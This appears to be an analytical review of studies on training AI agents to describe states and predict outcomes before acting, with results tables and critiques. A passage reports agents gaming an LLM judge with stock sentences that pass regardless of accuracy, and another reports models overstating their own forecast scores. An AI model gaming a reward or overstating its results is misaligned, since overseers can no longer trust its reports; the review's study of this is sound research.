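| Task | Action-only, $A$ | Free reasoning, $F$ | State description only | Prediction only | Structured format, $S$ | $S - F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
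| FrozenLake | 0.09 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Navigation | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Overall | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The structured agent leads the action-only agent by 0.48 overall. Most of that lead, 0.39, comes from reasoning in any form before acting, and the remaining 0.09 comes from the structure.

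Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the demands of each task. Describing the state worked well in navigation, where the agent has to understand its current view, and predicting the next state worked well in manipulation, where it has to anticipate what the arm will do to the objects. Each part alone also did badly in at least one task, and they argue that the combination is valuable because it is stable. The structured agent matched or beat the free-reasoning agent in all five tasks, which neither part did alone.

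The lack of a gain in image reconstruction only slightly weakens their case. They describe the task as having no world dynamics, so the agent has little to predict, and even the action-only agent scored 0.76. Without this task, the format's average advantage over free reasoning rises from 0.09 to 0.11.

The Sokoban results support the format less well. Looking ahead should matter most in this game, yet the structured format added only 0.04, and the agent that reasoned and predicted without describing the state had the lowest score of the five. The action-only agent did as well as the one that reasoned freely. With one box and a small board, the model may learn which moves suit which picture, which would leave little for written planning to add. If so, this version of Sokoban is a poor test of planning, and a larger board with more boxes might give a different result.

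The summary in the Stanford AI Lab post conflicts with the post's own results table. The summary ranks the styles by their improvement over action-only output, with 12% for free reasoning, 18% for state description, 20% for prediction and 25% for the two combined. In the table, however, state description alone scores well below free reasoning.

### One drawer accounts for half the advantage

More than half of the structured format's overall gain over free reasoning came from robot manipulation. The agents' scores varied widely across its four sub-tasks.

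| Sub-task | Action-only | Free reasoning | State description only | Prediction only | Structured format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stack | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Drawer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Align | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

In the drawer sub-task, the agent has to put an apple in a drawer and close it. The structured agent succeeded 88% of the time, and the free-reasoning agent never did. This difference adds 0.22 to the structured format's manipulation average and 0.044 to its overall average, which is half of its total advantage. Without the drawer sub-task, the overall scores would be about 0.76 for the structured format and 0.72 for free reasoning.

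Every sub-task score is a multiple of one eighth, which suggests that each sub-task had only eight test cases. If so, the improvement in stacking from 0.63 to 0.88 is two extra successes, and the drop in aligning is one extra failure. The drawer result is too large to attribute to the choice of test cases, because it would mean seven successes out of eight compared with none.

The drawer result is also the best evidence in the experiment that prediction matters. The prediction-only agent had the same scores as the free-reasoning agent on the other three sub-tasks. Both agents that wrote predictions learned to close the drawer, and the other three agents did not. Thinking ahead plausibly helps here because the agent can give only two commands per turn, so it has to pick up and place the apple in one turn and push the drawer shut in a later one. An agent that has just written that the drawer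 will still be open may be more likely to close it next.

Luck in training could also explain the result. Before training, the model solved none of the manipulation tasks, so each agent had to discover successful command sequences by trial and error. The right way to push the drawer seems especially hard to guess, because none of the eight commercial models Wang and colleagues tested managed it. If an agent happens to find the right push early, training can reinforce it, while another agent may never find it. Writing a prediction might make that discovery more likely, but two successful runs are too few to show this.

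### Failures of planning or of training

Two results are hard to explain as differences in planning. The action-only agent scored zero in navigation and manipulation, although it matched the free-reasoning agent in Sokoban. The agent that described the state scored zero in all four manipulation sub-tasks.

The second result is stranger. That agent differed from the free-reasoning agent only in having to describe the scene first, and placing an object is simple enough that the free-reasoning agent always succeeded. A mistaken description might sometimes mislead the agent, but it would be odd for descriptions to ruin every attempt. When the agent also had to write a prediction, its score rose from 0 to 0.91. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single part can hurt where the model's prior knowledge fits the task badly, but they do not test this explanation.

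A simpler explanation is that an agent that almost never succeeds has few rewarded attempts to learn from during training. Manipulation gives partial credit for completing stages of a task, but the agent still has to reach those stages. An agent whose success rate stays at zero can keep collecting its format reward every turn without improving at the task.

The action-only scores also fit this account. Before training, the model succeeded in 24% of navigation tasks and 14% of FrozenLake tasks when it reasoned freely. After training, the action-only agent succeeded in no navigation tasks and 9% of FrozenLake tasks. The comparison is imperfect because only the untrained model reasoned before acting, but a trained agent that never gets near an object in a simulated home has probably failed to learn the task. Its score is therefore weak evidence of how well a competent agent could navigate without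 writing anything before it acts.

The prompts may have contributed to the action-only agent's poor results. A development version of the project's code, in a commit by jameskrw, contains navigation prompts for all five styles. The action-only prompt includes an instruction to give only the answer, but the garbage-can example that comes first contains several sentences of reasoning. The Sokoban prompt in the same commit has no such contradiction, and the action-only agent did well in Sokoban. The manipulation prompts that Wang and colleagues published for the other styles also contain worked reasoning, so the action-only manipulation prompt may have had the same conflict. However, the final experiments may have used different prompts, and this explanation does not cover FrozenLake, where the published prompts have no long worked example and the action-only agent still did badly.

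Wang and colleagues used three other methods to train agents with the full structured format. Changing the training algorithm had similar effects even in these agents.

| Training method, all with the structured format | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Navigation | Manipulation | Image reconstruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO that also trains on observations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
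| GRPO | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| PPO with one training signal per turn | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| PPO as used in the five-way comparison | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The first method did badly because it treats the environment's observations as if the agent had written them, so it trains the agent on text and images that the agent does not control. The next two methods avoid this mistake, and both produced agents that solved every aligning task but no placing, stacking or drawer tasks. These agents described the state and predicted the outcome at every turn, yet they scored zero on tasks that the free-reasoning agent in the main comparison always solved. Unsuccessful training therefore often leads to a score of zero in manipulation, with or without the structure.

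The format also mattered less than the algorithm. Switching from GRPO to the main method raised the structured agent's overall score by 0.22, more than twice the gain from adding the structure to free reasoning. Wang and colleagues did not train free-reasoning agents with the other methods, so it is unclear whether the structured format would still outperform free reasoning with them.

### How much a second run might differ

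Wang and colleagues report one score for each style and task, without error bars or results from repeated runs. This matters because reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different agents from the same starting model. Small random differences early in training affect which attempts succeed, and therefore what the agent practises next.

The free-reasoning agent built on the same 3-billion-parameter model scores 0.57 on Sokoban in the main comparison but 0.43 in an appendix. Wang and colleagues do not explain the difference, and the settings or length of training may have differed. Still, the structured format's advantage is smaller than this 0.14 gap in every task except manipulation.

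Variation this large could hide a benefit as easily as create one. With 0.43 as the baseline, the structured format would gain 0.18 in Sokoban instead of 0.04. The variation could also explain why the effects of the two parts are not additive. In Sokoban, adding only the description to free reasoning lowered the score by 0.01 and adding only the prediction lowered it by 0.16, but adding both raised it by 0.04. The prediction may be useful only when it starts from an explicit description, as the argument for the structure would suggest, or the prediction-only agent may have scored low by chance.

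Tests with other models do not show what the format contributes, because they have no matching scores for free reasoning. In Sokoban, the structured format reached 0.63 with a second Qwen model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 0.36 with InternVL3-2B, a smaller model from another family. The two Qwen models' scores differ by only 0.02, so the larger size seems to have brought little benefit by itself. The runs do show that the training method can work on more than one size of Qwen model.

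It is also unclear what the free-reasoning agent was writing by the end of training, because the published case studies show only how the structured agents' text changed. The free-reasoning agent had to write something before acting, but a few meaningless words would have been enough. It may have stopped reasoning during training, as agents in the *RAGEN* experiments often did. Its tie with the action-only agent in Sokoban is consistent with that.

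Repeating the main comparison would take fairly little compute. Each run took four to eight hours on half of a server with eight H100 processors. Running the free-reasoning and structured agents several times in navigation and manipulation would show whether the two largest gains are reliable.

### Three ways to write the state

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the notation used to describe states matters. All the agents in this experiment used the full structured format, but they wrote the current and predicted states in different notations. One wrote ordinary sentences, such as "The box is below the player." Another drew the board as a grid of symbols, like the one shown earlier for Sokoban. A third listed the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets in a dictionary, a data layout that pairs each name with a value. *VAGEN* calls this third notation "structured", a label unrelated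 to the full structured format that all the agents used.

| Notation | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentences | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | Not tested |
| Dictionary of coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| Free reasoning, from the main comparison | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Sentences worked best in both grid games. Wang and colleagues think the model had too little experience with symbol grids to use them well, and that it could not reliably read exact positions from a picture. A vague sentence can still be right. "The box is below the player" remains true if the model's distance estimate is off by a square, while a coordinate would be wrong.

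In manipulation, the prompt supplied the coordinates, so the agent could copy them instead of estimating them. There the dictionary did slightly better than sentences (0.94 against 0.91). In its abstract, *VAGEN* calls such notation "essential" for precise manipulation, but the difference comes from a single sub-task and would amount to one test case out of 32. *VAGEN* also claims in its introduction that symbol grids were the least effective notation. This is true of FrozenLake but not of Sokoban, where the dictionary did much worse than the grids.

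The source of the coordinates seems to matter more than the notation. In Chen and colleagues' test, the coordinates that made Sokoban boards more familiar to the model came from the environment and were correct. In *VAGEN*'s Sokoban, the agent had to produce the coordinates from an image and could easily get them wrong.

This result is a problem for the view that the structure itself improves planning. In Sokoban, the agent that wrote coordinates followed the same order of description, reasoning, prediction and action as the agent that wrote sentences, and could earn the same reward for doing so. It scored 0.28, half as much as an agent that wrote nothing before acting. If the order alone produced the benefit, changing the notation should not have made the agent worse than one that wrote nothing. What the agent writes in each part evidently matters. The agent may have written false positions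 that misled it, which is plausible but unconfirmed because Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate the descriptions were in each notation.

### Why beating commercial models does not test the format

*VAGEN* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters outperformed much larger commercial ones. The structured agent scored 0.76, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5, and a version with an added accuracy reward and a different way of assigning credit scored 0.82. Stanford AI Lab presents the 0.82 result as evidence that training in explicit world modelling is more effective than making models larger.

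The comparison changes too many things at once to support a conclusion about the format. The small model had been trained on these environments, and the commercial models had not. Training a model to place objects with a particular robot arm should improve its performance on that task, whatever format it writes in. With free reasoning, the same training raised the small model's score from 0.21 to 0.67, level with o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro and above GPT-4o, and the structure added a further 0.09.

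The choice of tasks also strongly affected the ranking. GPT-5 scored the same as the trained free-reasoning agent on each of the four manipulation sub-tasks, including zero on the drawer. Without the drawer, GPT-5's overall score would be about 0.80, ahead of the structured agent's 0.76. The structured agent's narrow lead therefore depends on the drawer sub-task, which it had practised and GPT-5 had not.

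Some of the commercial models' answers were also restricted. Wang and colleagues list a limit of 150 or 400 tokens per answer for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left little room for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety policy blocked some of its answers in navigation and manipulation, so its scores cover only the remaining answers. All these models are now more than a year old.

Wang and colleagues also prompted the commercial models only with free reasoning, so these scores include no comparison between formats.

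## The view that written predictions help only when trained to be accurate

Wang and colleagues tried three notations in Sokoban under the same format and got very different scores, so the content of the agent's text must matter as well as its layout. The second view builds on this result. It holds that the format helps only after training has made the predictions accurate, because an agent that has only learned to fill in a prediction will write one that sounds right but may be false, and a false prediction is useless at best.

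*Internalizing the Future* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case for this view. It describes a "format-capability gap", in which an agent learns to write convincing passages about the future without learning to predict it. Its remedy is a long training process that builds the ability to predict before adding the written format.

### Foresight in form only

Zhang and colleagues use a format similar to the structured one. Before each action, their agent predicts how the rest of the task will go, picks out a few keywords, assesses the plan and states its confidence of success as a percentage. It then reasons and acts. They ask for a summary because predicting raw feedback, such as the text of every search result, would waste the model's capacity on wording and let errors accumulate from step to step.

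The first attempt used the usual recipe of fine-tuning on examples in the format, followed by reinforcement learning. The model, Youtu-LLM-2B, has 2 billion parameters and answers questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia. After fine-tuning, 99.86% of its outputs had the right layout, but the content could be poor. For example, when asked who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, the agent predicted that a search would provide a direct answer, wrote that its current observation already contained that answer, and put its confidence at 100%. In the same output, it also wrote that it was not getting the right results.

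Proponents of this view argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are good at drawing out abilities a model already has but bad at creating new ones, so a model that has never learned how searches tend to unfold can only learn to imitate the tone of accurate predictions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other models. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers across seven sets of questions.

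| Model | Fine-tuning, no format | Fine-tuning, with format | After reinforcement learning, no format | After reinforcement learning, with format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youtu-LLM-2B | 38.2 | 37.4 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.8 | 26.0 | 40.2 | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 45.8 | 54.8 | 53.5 |

The format changed no score by more than 1.3 points. The individual results suggest that six of the sets have 500 questions and the seventh has 125. If so, sampling error alone would be about one point on each average. The table is good evidence that the format by itself adds little on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that inaccurate predictions add noise and hurt performance, but the table gives this hardly any support. After reinforcement learning, their own model did slightly better with the format than without it.

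In *VAGEN*'s five-way comparison, by contrast, the format beat free reasoning even without a reward for accurate predictions. The difference may be due to luck in training or to the tasks. An agent that practises moving blocks with a robot arm can learn what its commands do by trial and error, while the results of a search depend on facts that vary with every question.

### Building the ability before the format

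The proposed remedy has three stages, starting with mid-training, in which a model learns from a large amount of specialised text after general pre-training and before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used 200 billion tokens of recorded agent behavior, including web research, programming and mathematics. They inserted descriptions of the future at random steps, mostly in the research and mathematics records.

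A much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, wrote these descriptions using the agent's current observation and the rest of the record, including what happened next. Each description contains a roadmap to the answer, an explanation of what information is still missing, a confidence figure and the next step. The training text places this block, $z_t$, before the action that the agent took. The smaller model is given only the history $h_t$ when it learns to produce the block, so training raises $P(z_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of the right roadmap given that history.

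In one record, the question is which label released the seventeenth studio album by a reggae musician from Ivory Coast known as the "Bob Marley of Africa". The inserted roadmap is to identify the musician, confirm his name, search for the 2015 album and extract the label, with 85% confidence. DeepSeek was told not to include spoilers, so the roadmap should say "a candidate name" instead of the actual name. But it names Alpha Blondy before the agent has searched for anything. Such text could teach a model to present a guess as a forecast.

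The confidence figures are also rough. Measuring the true chance of success at each step would require dozens of fresh attempts from that point, so DeepSeek estimated it. DeepSeek was told that the recorded future was a verified path to success and that it should give high confidence when that path was direct. The figure therefore reflects how direct the successful path looked more than the chance of success. Zhang and colleagues accept the inaccuracy because they expect reinforcement learning to correct it.

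In the second stage, fine-tuning on about 4,000 search records and 2,000 mathematics records teaches the model to write its forecast in the required layout. Some fine-tuning is necessary. When reinforcement learning began without it, the search agent guessed instead of searching and scored only 23.7, even with the special mid-training.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with separate rewards for the forecast and for the reasoning and action. The forecast receives a grounding reward if its keywords appear in what the agent later does and finds. This is a loose test. In one fine-tuning example, the keywords are "agent, target, biographical, fact, search", which would suit almost any question about a person. The forecast also receives a calibration reward based on the agent's stated confidence.

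### How the calibration reward works

A calibrated agent is right about 60% of the time when it states 60% confidence. To encourage this, Zhang and colleagues use

$$R_{\text{calib}} = I - (q - I)^2$$

where $q$ is the stated confidence, written as a number from 0 to 1, and $I$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. Suppose the agent answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time.

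| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

The agent earns the highest average reward by stating its true success rate. If that rate is $p$ and the agent states $q$, the average reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. Overstating the chance of success therefore lowers the average reward as much as understating it by the same amount.

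Calibration matters more here because the agent's stated confidence also affects how it learns to act. The reasoning and action at each step earn credit when the final answer is correct, plus a smaller amount when the agent's confidence at that step is higher than at comparable steps. Without a penalty for false confidence, an agent could earn this extra credit by always claiming to be certain.

Zhang and colleagues give two worked cases as evidence that the confidence figures are meaningful. In one, the agent stays at 90% or above and finds the right role-playing game. In the other, it must name the organization that *Something Wicked This Way Comes* and *Toby Tyler* have in common. Its confidence starts at 95%, falls to 40%, returns to 90%, drops to 60% and ends at 5%, when it answers "Delta Tau Delta" instead of the correct answer, Disney. The final 5% was appropriate, but the opening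 95% was far too high and would have earned a reward of about −0.90. Showing that the agent is calibrated would require comparing its stated confidence with its success rate over many questions.

### What mid-training changed

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ability to predict accurately has to come first by running the format with and without the inserted futures. They trained both versions of the model on the same underlying records.

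| Mid-training and later stages | No format | With format | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records, fine-tuning only | 38.2 | 37.4 | −0.8 |
| Inserted futures, fine-tuning only | 39.9 | 41.8 | +1.9 |
| Ordinary records, then standard reinforcement learning | 46.1 | 47.0 | +0.9 |
| Inserted futures, then standard reinforcement learning | 45.2 | 49.1 | +3.9 |

This is the best evidence for the view. The inserted futures increased the benefit of the format by about three points, both before and after reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, they did not help an agent that wrote no forecasts, which scored 45.2 with them and 46.1 without. In this experiment, learning to forecast helped only when the agent wrote its forecasts down.

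The full pipeline, with the grounding and calibration rewards, reached 50.6. Most of the rise from 41.8 is the usual effect of reinforcement learning, which improved every version of the agent by 5 to 10 points. The special rewards added the last 1.5 points. Removing the grounding reward lowered the score only to 50.1, a difference well within sampling error. This is a problem for the view that predictions must be trained to be accurate, because only the grounding reward directly favors accurate predictions. The other 1.0 of the 1.5 points could come from better calibration or from the extra credit for confident steps, which Zhang and colleagues did not test separately.

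They also infer accuracy from task scores and examples, without measuring how often the forecasts came true. This matters because a sensible plan can come with a wrong forecast, as in the mid-trained model's answer to the chowder question. The model produced a much better plan, with four steps and a follow-up search in case the first results were ambiguous, and stated 90% confidence. But it changed the name to "Misty Murphy's Chowder" and expected a search to find the answer in TV guides and episode descriptions, although the line comes from an old comic song.

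The model may therefore have learned to plan by imitating DeepSeek, rather than learning to predict. DeepSeek is far more capable, and its descriptions would contain useful advice about breaking a question into searches even if their forecasts were poor. A control with mismatched futures from other records would help separate the two explanations.

Another result weakens the claim that post-training cannot supply the ability. Zhang and colleagues tested a method they call IWM, which takes its world-modelling data from earlier research on how agents learn from early experience. With ordinary mid-training and standard reinforcement learning, IWM scored 48.4. Its 2.3-point gain over the basic agent is about half the full pipeline's gain.

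The mathematics results add little. The agent solves problems from the AIME, an American competition for high-school students, using a Python interpreter for calculations. With standard reinforcement learning and ordinary mid-training, it solved 28.0% of problems per attempt with or without the format. The full pipeline reached 29.5%, and its pass@30 was 60.0%, compared with 57.8% for IWM, a difference of two problems out of 90. Mathematics is also a weak test of prediction, because the imagined future is mostly a list of the steps in a solution.

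### Would larger models need the same training?

Zhang and colleagues chose a model with 2 billion parameters partly because mid-training a larger one would have cost too much. *Qwen-AgentWorld* uses a similar training sequence with models of 35 and 397 billion parameters. Continued pre-training teaches the models how environments change, fine-tuning gets them to reason explicitly about the next state, and reinforcement learning makes their predictions more faithful. The resulting models predict better than leading general-purpose models, and the same training improved agents on seven benchmarks. These results show that the sequence can produce good predictions at a large scale, but they do not establish whether an agent should write predictions before it acts, because the main product is a separate simulator.

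Larger models may already have much of the ability to predict the results of their actions. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) tested this with probes, simple classifiers that were used to predict a program's properties after an edit from the model's internal activity before the edit appeared in its output. The study used two models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and neither had special training for the test. The probes found a signal that disappeared when the researchers shuffled the labels. If a model already represents the likely outcome of its work, training needs to bring that knowledge into its text and actions, which is easier than creating the knowledge. However, a probe's success does not show that the model can state the outcome in words or use it.

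### How *VAGEN* rewards accuracy

Search results are hard to check against a forecast, but a Sokoban board is easy. In *VAGEN*, Wang and colleagues took advantage of this by adding an accuracy reward to the structured agent's training. At each turn the agent receives

$$r_t^{\text{reason}} = \beta_s\, \mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, \mathbb{I}(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1})$$

The first term compares the agent's state description $\hat{s}_t$ with the true state $s_t$, and the second compares its prediction $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ with the actual next state. Each comparison gives a score from 0 to 1, weighted by 0.5. An agent that describes the board correctly but mispredicts the result of its move earns 0.5. The rewards for layout and for finishing the task stay the same.

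Wang and colleagues first tried to score the agent's text with CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits an image, but it was not sensitive enough to small differences in position. They then used a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, as the judge instead. The environment supplies the true state as text (for instance, that the box is above the player and in the same column), and the judge checks whether the agent's sentence agrees with it.

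The judge's instructions are lenient, and some of them test something other than prediction. In Sokoban, the agent needs to get directions right but not distances. In FrozenLake, the judge should accept a prediction whose direction "aligns with needed movement". In navigation, a prediction such as "I will move left" can pass if the target is on the left. In FrozenLake and navigation, the agent can therefore earn the prediction reward by naming the right way to go. The reward then acts as a hint about the next action, based on information the agent cannot see, so a higher score does not necessarily come from better predictions.

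### Giving each turn its own credit

Rewards for individual turns are of limited use if the agent cannot tell which turn earned them. *VAGEN*'s basic method adds up the rewards for the whole attempt and delivers the total at the last token. Training then passes the signal backward through every token the agent wrote. Wang and colleagues replaced this with a two-level method, Bi-Level GAE, which first works out how much better or worse each turn went than expected:

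$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma \lambda A_{t+1}$$

$r_t$ is the reward for turn $t$, and $V_t$ is a second network's estimate of the reward still to come. The turn's credit $A_t$ is the surprise at that turn, $\delta_t$, plus a share of the credit from later turns, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the size of that share. The method attaches $A_t$ to the last token of the turn and passes it back through the turn's earlier tokens.

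Suppose an attempt has two turns and the second network estimates a reward of 1 for each. The agent describes and predicts correctly in the first turn and receives 1.5, including 0.5 for layout. In the second turn it gets both wrong and receives 0.5. The total is 2, which matches the estimate, so the total alone gives no reason to change anything. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the two-level method gives the second turn a credit of −0.5 and the first a credit of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, so training encourages the accurate text and discourages the false text.

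### What the two additions achieved together

With both additions, the structured agent's overall score rose from 0.76 to 0.82.

| Task | Format reward only | With accuracy reward and turn-level credit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| FrozenLake | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Navigation | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Robot manipulation | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| Image reconstruction (turn-level credit only) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
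| Overall | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

Sokoban accounts for three fifths of the gain. The improvement in manipulation may be smaller than it looks, because Wang and colleagues switched that task to the dictionary of coordinates for their later experiments. An agent using the dictionary had scored 0.94 without the additions, which leaves a gain of only 0.03.

Their ablations add one part at a time and compare success rates during training. The accuracy reward alone consistently improved on the basic agent, though they think scoring each attempt with a single total at the end limited the gains. Turn-level credit alone produced large but uneven gains, and training could become unstable where rewards were rare or inaccurate. Training was most stable when the two were combined.

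Turn-level credit can also help an agent that is not required to make predictions. Adding it to free reasoning raised the success rate in one environment from 0.39 to 0.62, so part of the 0.06 gain may be unrelated to predictions. In Sokoban, however, the free-reasoning agent stayed at 0.43. This suggests that the accuracy reward was important to the structured agent's large gain there, although the two agents had different starting scores and each result may come from a single run.

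The benefit in Sokoban also varied between models. The two additions raised a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters from 0.63 to 0.92, but raised InternVL3-2B only from 0.36 to 0.39. Zhang and colleagues' argument may explain the difference, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen accurate descriptions that the model sometimes produces, and a model that rarely reads the board correctly produces few of them.

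Some agents learned to satisfy the judge with stock sentences general enough to pass in many situations. Wang and colleagues saw this most clearly in agents trained with turn-level credit. Late in training, one Sokoban agent wrote that it would "push the box left to the target" when the target was directly above the box. To counter this, a language model converts each sentence into a list of positions, and a program compares that list with the true one. The program also subtracts 0.1 when the agent repeats one of its most frequent sentences and the match is poor, but it does not penalize repeating a correct sentence.

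### Choosing what a coding agent should predict

An accurate prediction can still be useless if it concerns the wrong thing. Yu (2026) makes this argument about coding agents in *Predict the Product, Not the Observation*. When an agent edits a file, the state changes in a way that the next observation may not reveal. The environment returns the same confirmation whether or not the edit fixes the bug, so an agent could predict that message perfectly without knowing whether its program works. Even the agent's own tests can give different results from the official tests that decide whether it has solved the task.

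Yu concludes that the agent should forecast the state of the product it is building, meaning whether the code passes the official tests and how the program behaves when it runs on screen. The training method, PreVision, adds verified forecasts of this state to the agent's reasoning at key decision points, so that the agent learns to predict the outcome and act on its prediction. As in Zhang and colleagues' mid-training, the training text includes information about the future that the agent didn't have when it acted. PreVision takes this information from verified outcomes, while Zhang and colleagues used another model's estimate of the chance of success.

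Yu measured the effect with ProWM-Bench, which tests an agent's actions and predictions on the same tasks from real software repositories. PreVision raised the share of successful attempts by 10.4 percentage points on the SWE-MM tasks and by 7.7 points on a set combining SWE-rebench V2 and ScaleSWE. The agent's predictions also improved. Because both gains came on tasks of practical value, this supports the accuracy view more strongly than the search experiment does.

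The baseline was agent-only training, which teaches an agent to do the tasks but not to forecast the product. The gains therefore combine the effects of writing forecasts and verifying them. They may also come from the extra information about official test results in the training text. Training an agent on equally long but unverified forecasts would show how much of the gain depends on accuracy.

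The coding agent in *ANTE* (2026) predicts more immediate outcomes. Before each action, it summarizes what works and what is broken, then forecasts whether the check that its action runs will pass and whether the command will finish without an error. It also marks the forecast TRUST or ABSTAIN, so it can decline to commit when it does not know. These forecasts are easy to verify at every step because running the command immediately shows whether they were right. They are still open to Yu's objection, since code can pass a local check and fail the official tests.

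Current models are poor at forecasting official results without this kind of training. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, each model read the log of its own finished attempt and forecast its score on hidden test cases. The models were told that the hidden cases differed from the ones available during the work, and were asked for the main risk. Every model's forecasts were still too high on average, by 13 points for Beam 1.0 and up to 40 points for Gemini 4 Argon. On tasks whose hidden cases differed by design, the models predicted only 27% of the gap between their scores on the available and hidden cases.

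## The view that prediction belongs in training, not in the output

On a third view, prediction helps because the agent practises it during training. Learning the effects of actions improves the model's weights, so the agent chooses better actions even if it never writes a prediction while it works. If this is right, the structured format adds unnecessary text to every turn once training has ended.

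*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, distinguishes methods that use prediction only as a training warm-up that has a lasting effect on the weights from methods that also have the agent write predictions and use them to choose actions.

### A training signal at every turn

The argument starts from how little an agent learns from task rewards. An attempt at an ALFWorld task may take 30 steps and earn a single number for success or failure, and a model that never succeeds gets almost nothing to learn from. But every step also produced an observation, which records what the action did. Training can use that text as a target:

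$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WM}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the observation the environment returned. Observations from failed attempts can also serve as targets, and nobody has to label them.

The same weights also define the policy. During prediction training the model reads an action and writes its consequence, but when it acts it reads the history and writes an action. The loss does not require the model to apply what it learns in one task to the other. Proponents expect this transfer because both tasks depend on the same facts, such as which containers the agent has to open before it can see inside.

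### Practising prediction before learning to act

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from expert demonstrations. At each state the expert visited, the agent proposes several other actions, and the program carries them out and records the results. On a travel website, for example, the agent might enter an invalid date and get an error message. The model first learns to predict the results of both these actions and the expert's, and then learns to imitate the expert. It makes no predictions when it acts. The IWM method that gained 2.3 points in the search experiments described earlier comes from this paper.

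*Agent Learning via Early Experience* reports that practising prediction first raised the success rate in ALFWorld from 78.1% to 82.8%, and from 64.1% to 70.3% on tasks unlike those in training. It also reports that models trained this way still performed better after all models received the same reinforcement learning.

A later reproduction in *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller gain from prediction, because its stronger imitation baseline left little for prediction to add. Imitation alone reached 84.9% on familiar tasks and 77.6% on unfamiliar ones, and adding prediction raised these scores to only 85.6% and 78.1%.

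Yu, Peng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is a poor way to teach prediction because it rewards exact wording. A model that predicts "a mug and a tomato" loses credit if the environment lists the tomato first. Their method, RWML, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model reads the history and an action, reasons, and predicts the next observation. An embedding model then turns the prediction and the real observation into vectors that reflect their meaning. In ALFWorld, the reward is 1 if the cosine distance between the two vectors is below 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The training data come from the model's own attempts, with most of the easiest cases removed.

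They tested the method in ALFWorld and in τ²-bench, where the agent acts as a customer-service representative, talking to a simulated customer and using software tools. The scores are success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Format reward only, on the same data | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Prediction, by fine-tuning | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| Prediction, by RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
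| Task rewards only | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Prediction by fine-tuning, then task rewards | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| Prediction by RWML, then task rewards | 87.9 | 43.7 |

RWML more than doubled the ALFWorld score without rewarding the model for completing tasks. A control model received the same data and the same amount of training but was rewarded only for well-formed output, and it barely improved. Exposure to the environment and practice with the output format therefore explain little of RWML's gain.

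The evidence is weaker for the final comparison, in which adding RWML to training with task rewards raised scores by 6.9 points in ALFWorld and 5.7 in τ²-bench. These differences are several times the variation between the three runs, but the format-only model was never trained further with task rewards. The fine-tuned model is a partial substitute for that missing control. It practised prediction on the same data and then gained nothing in ALFWorld, so the way a model learns to predict evidently matters too.

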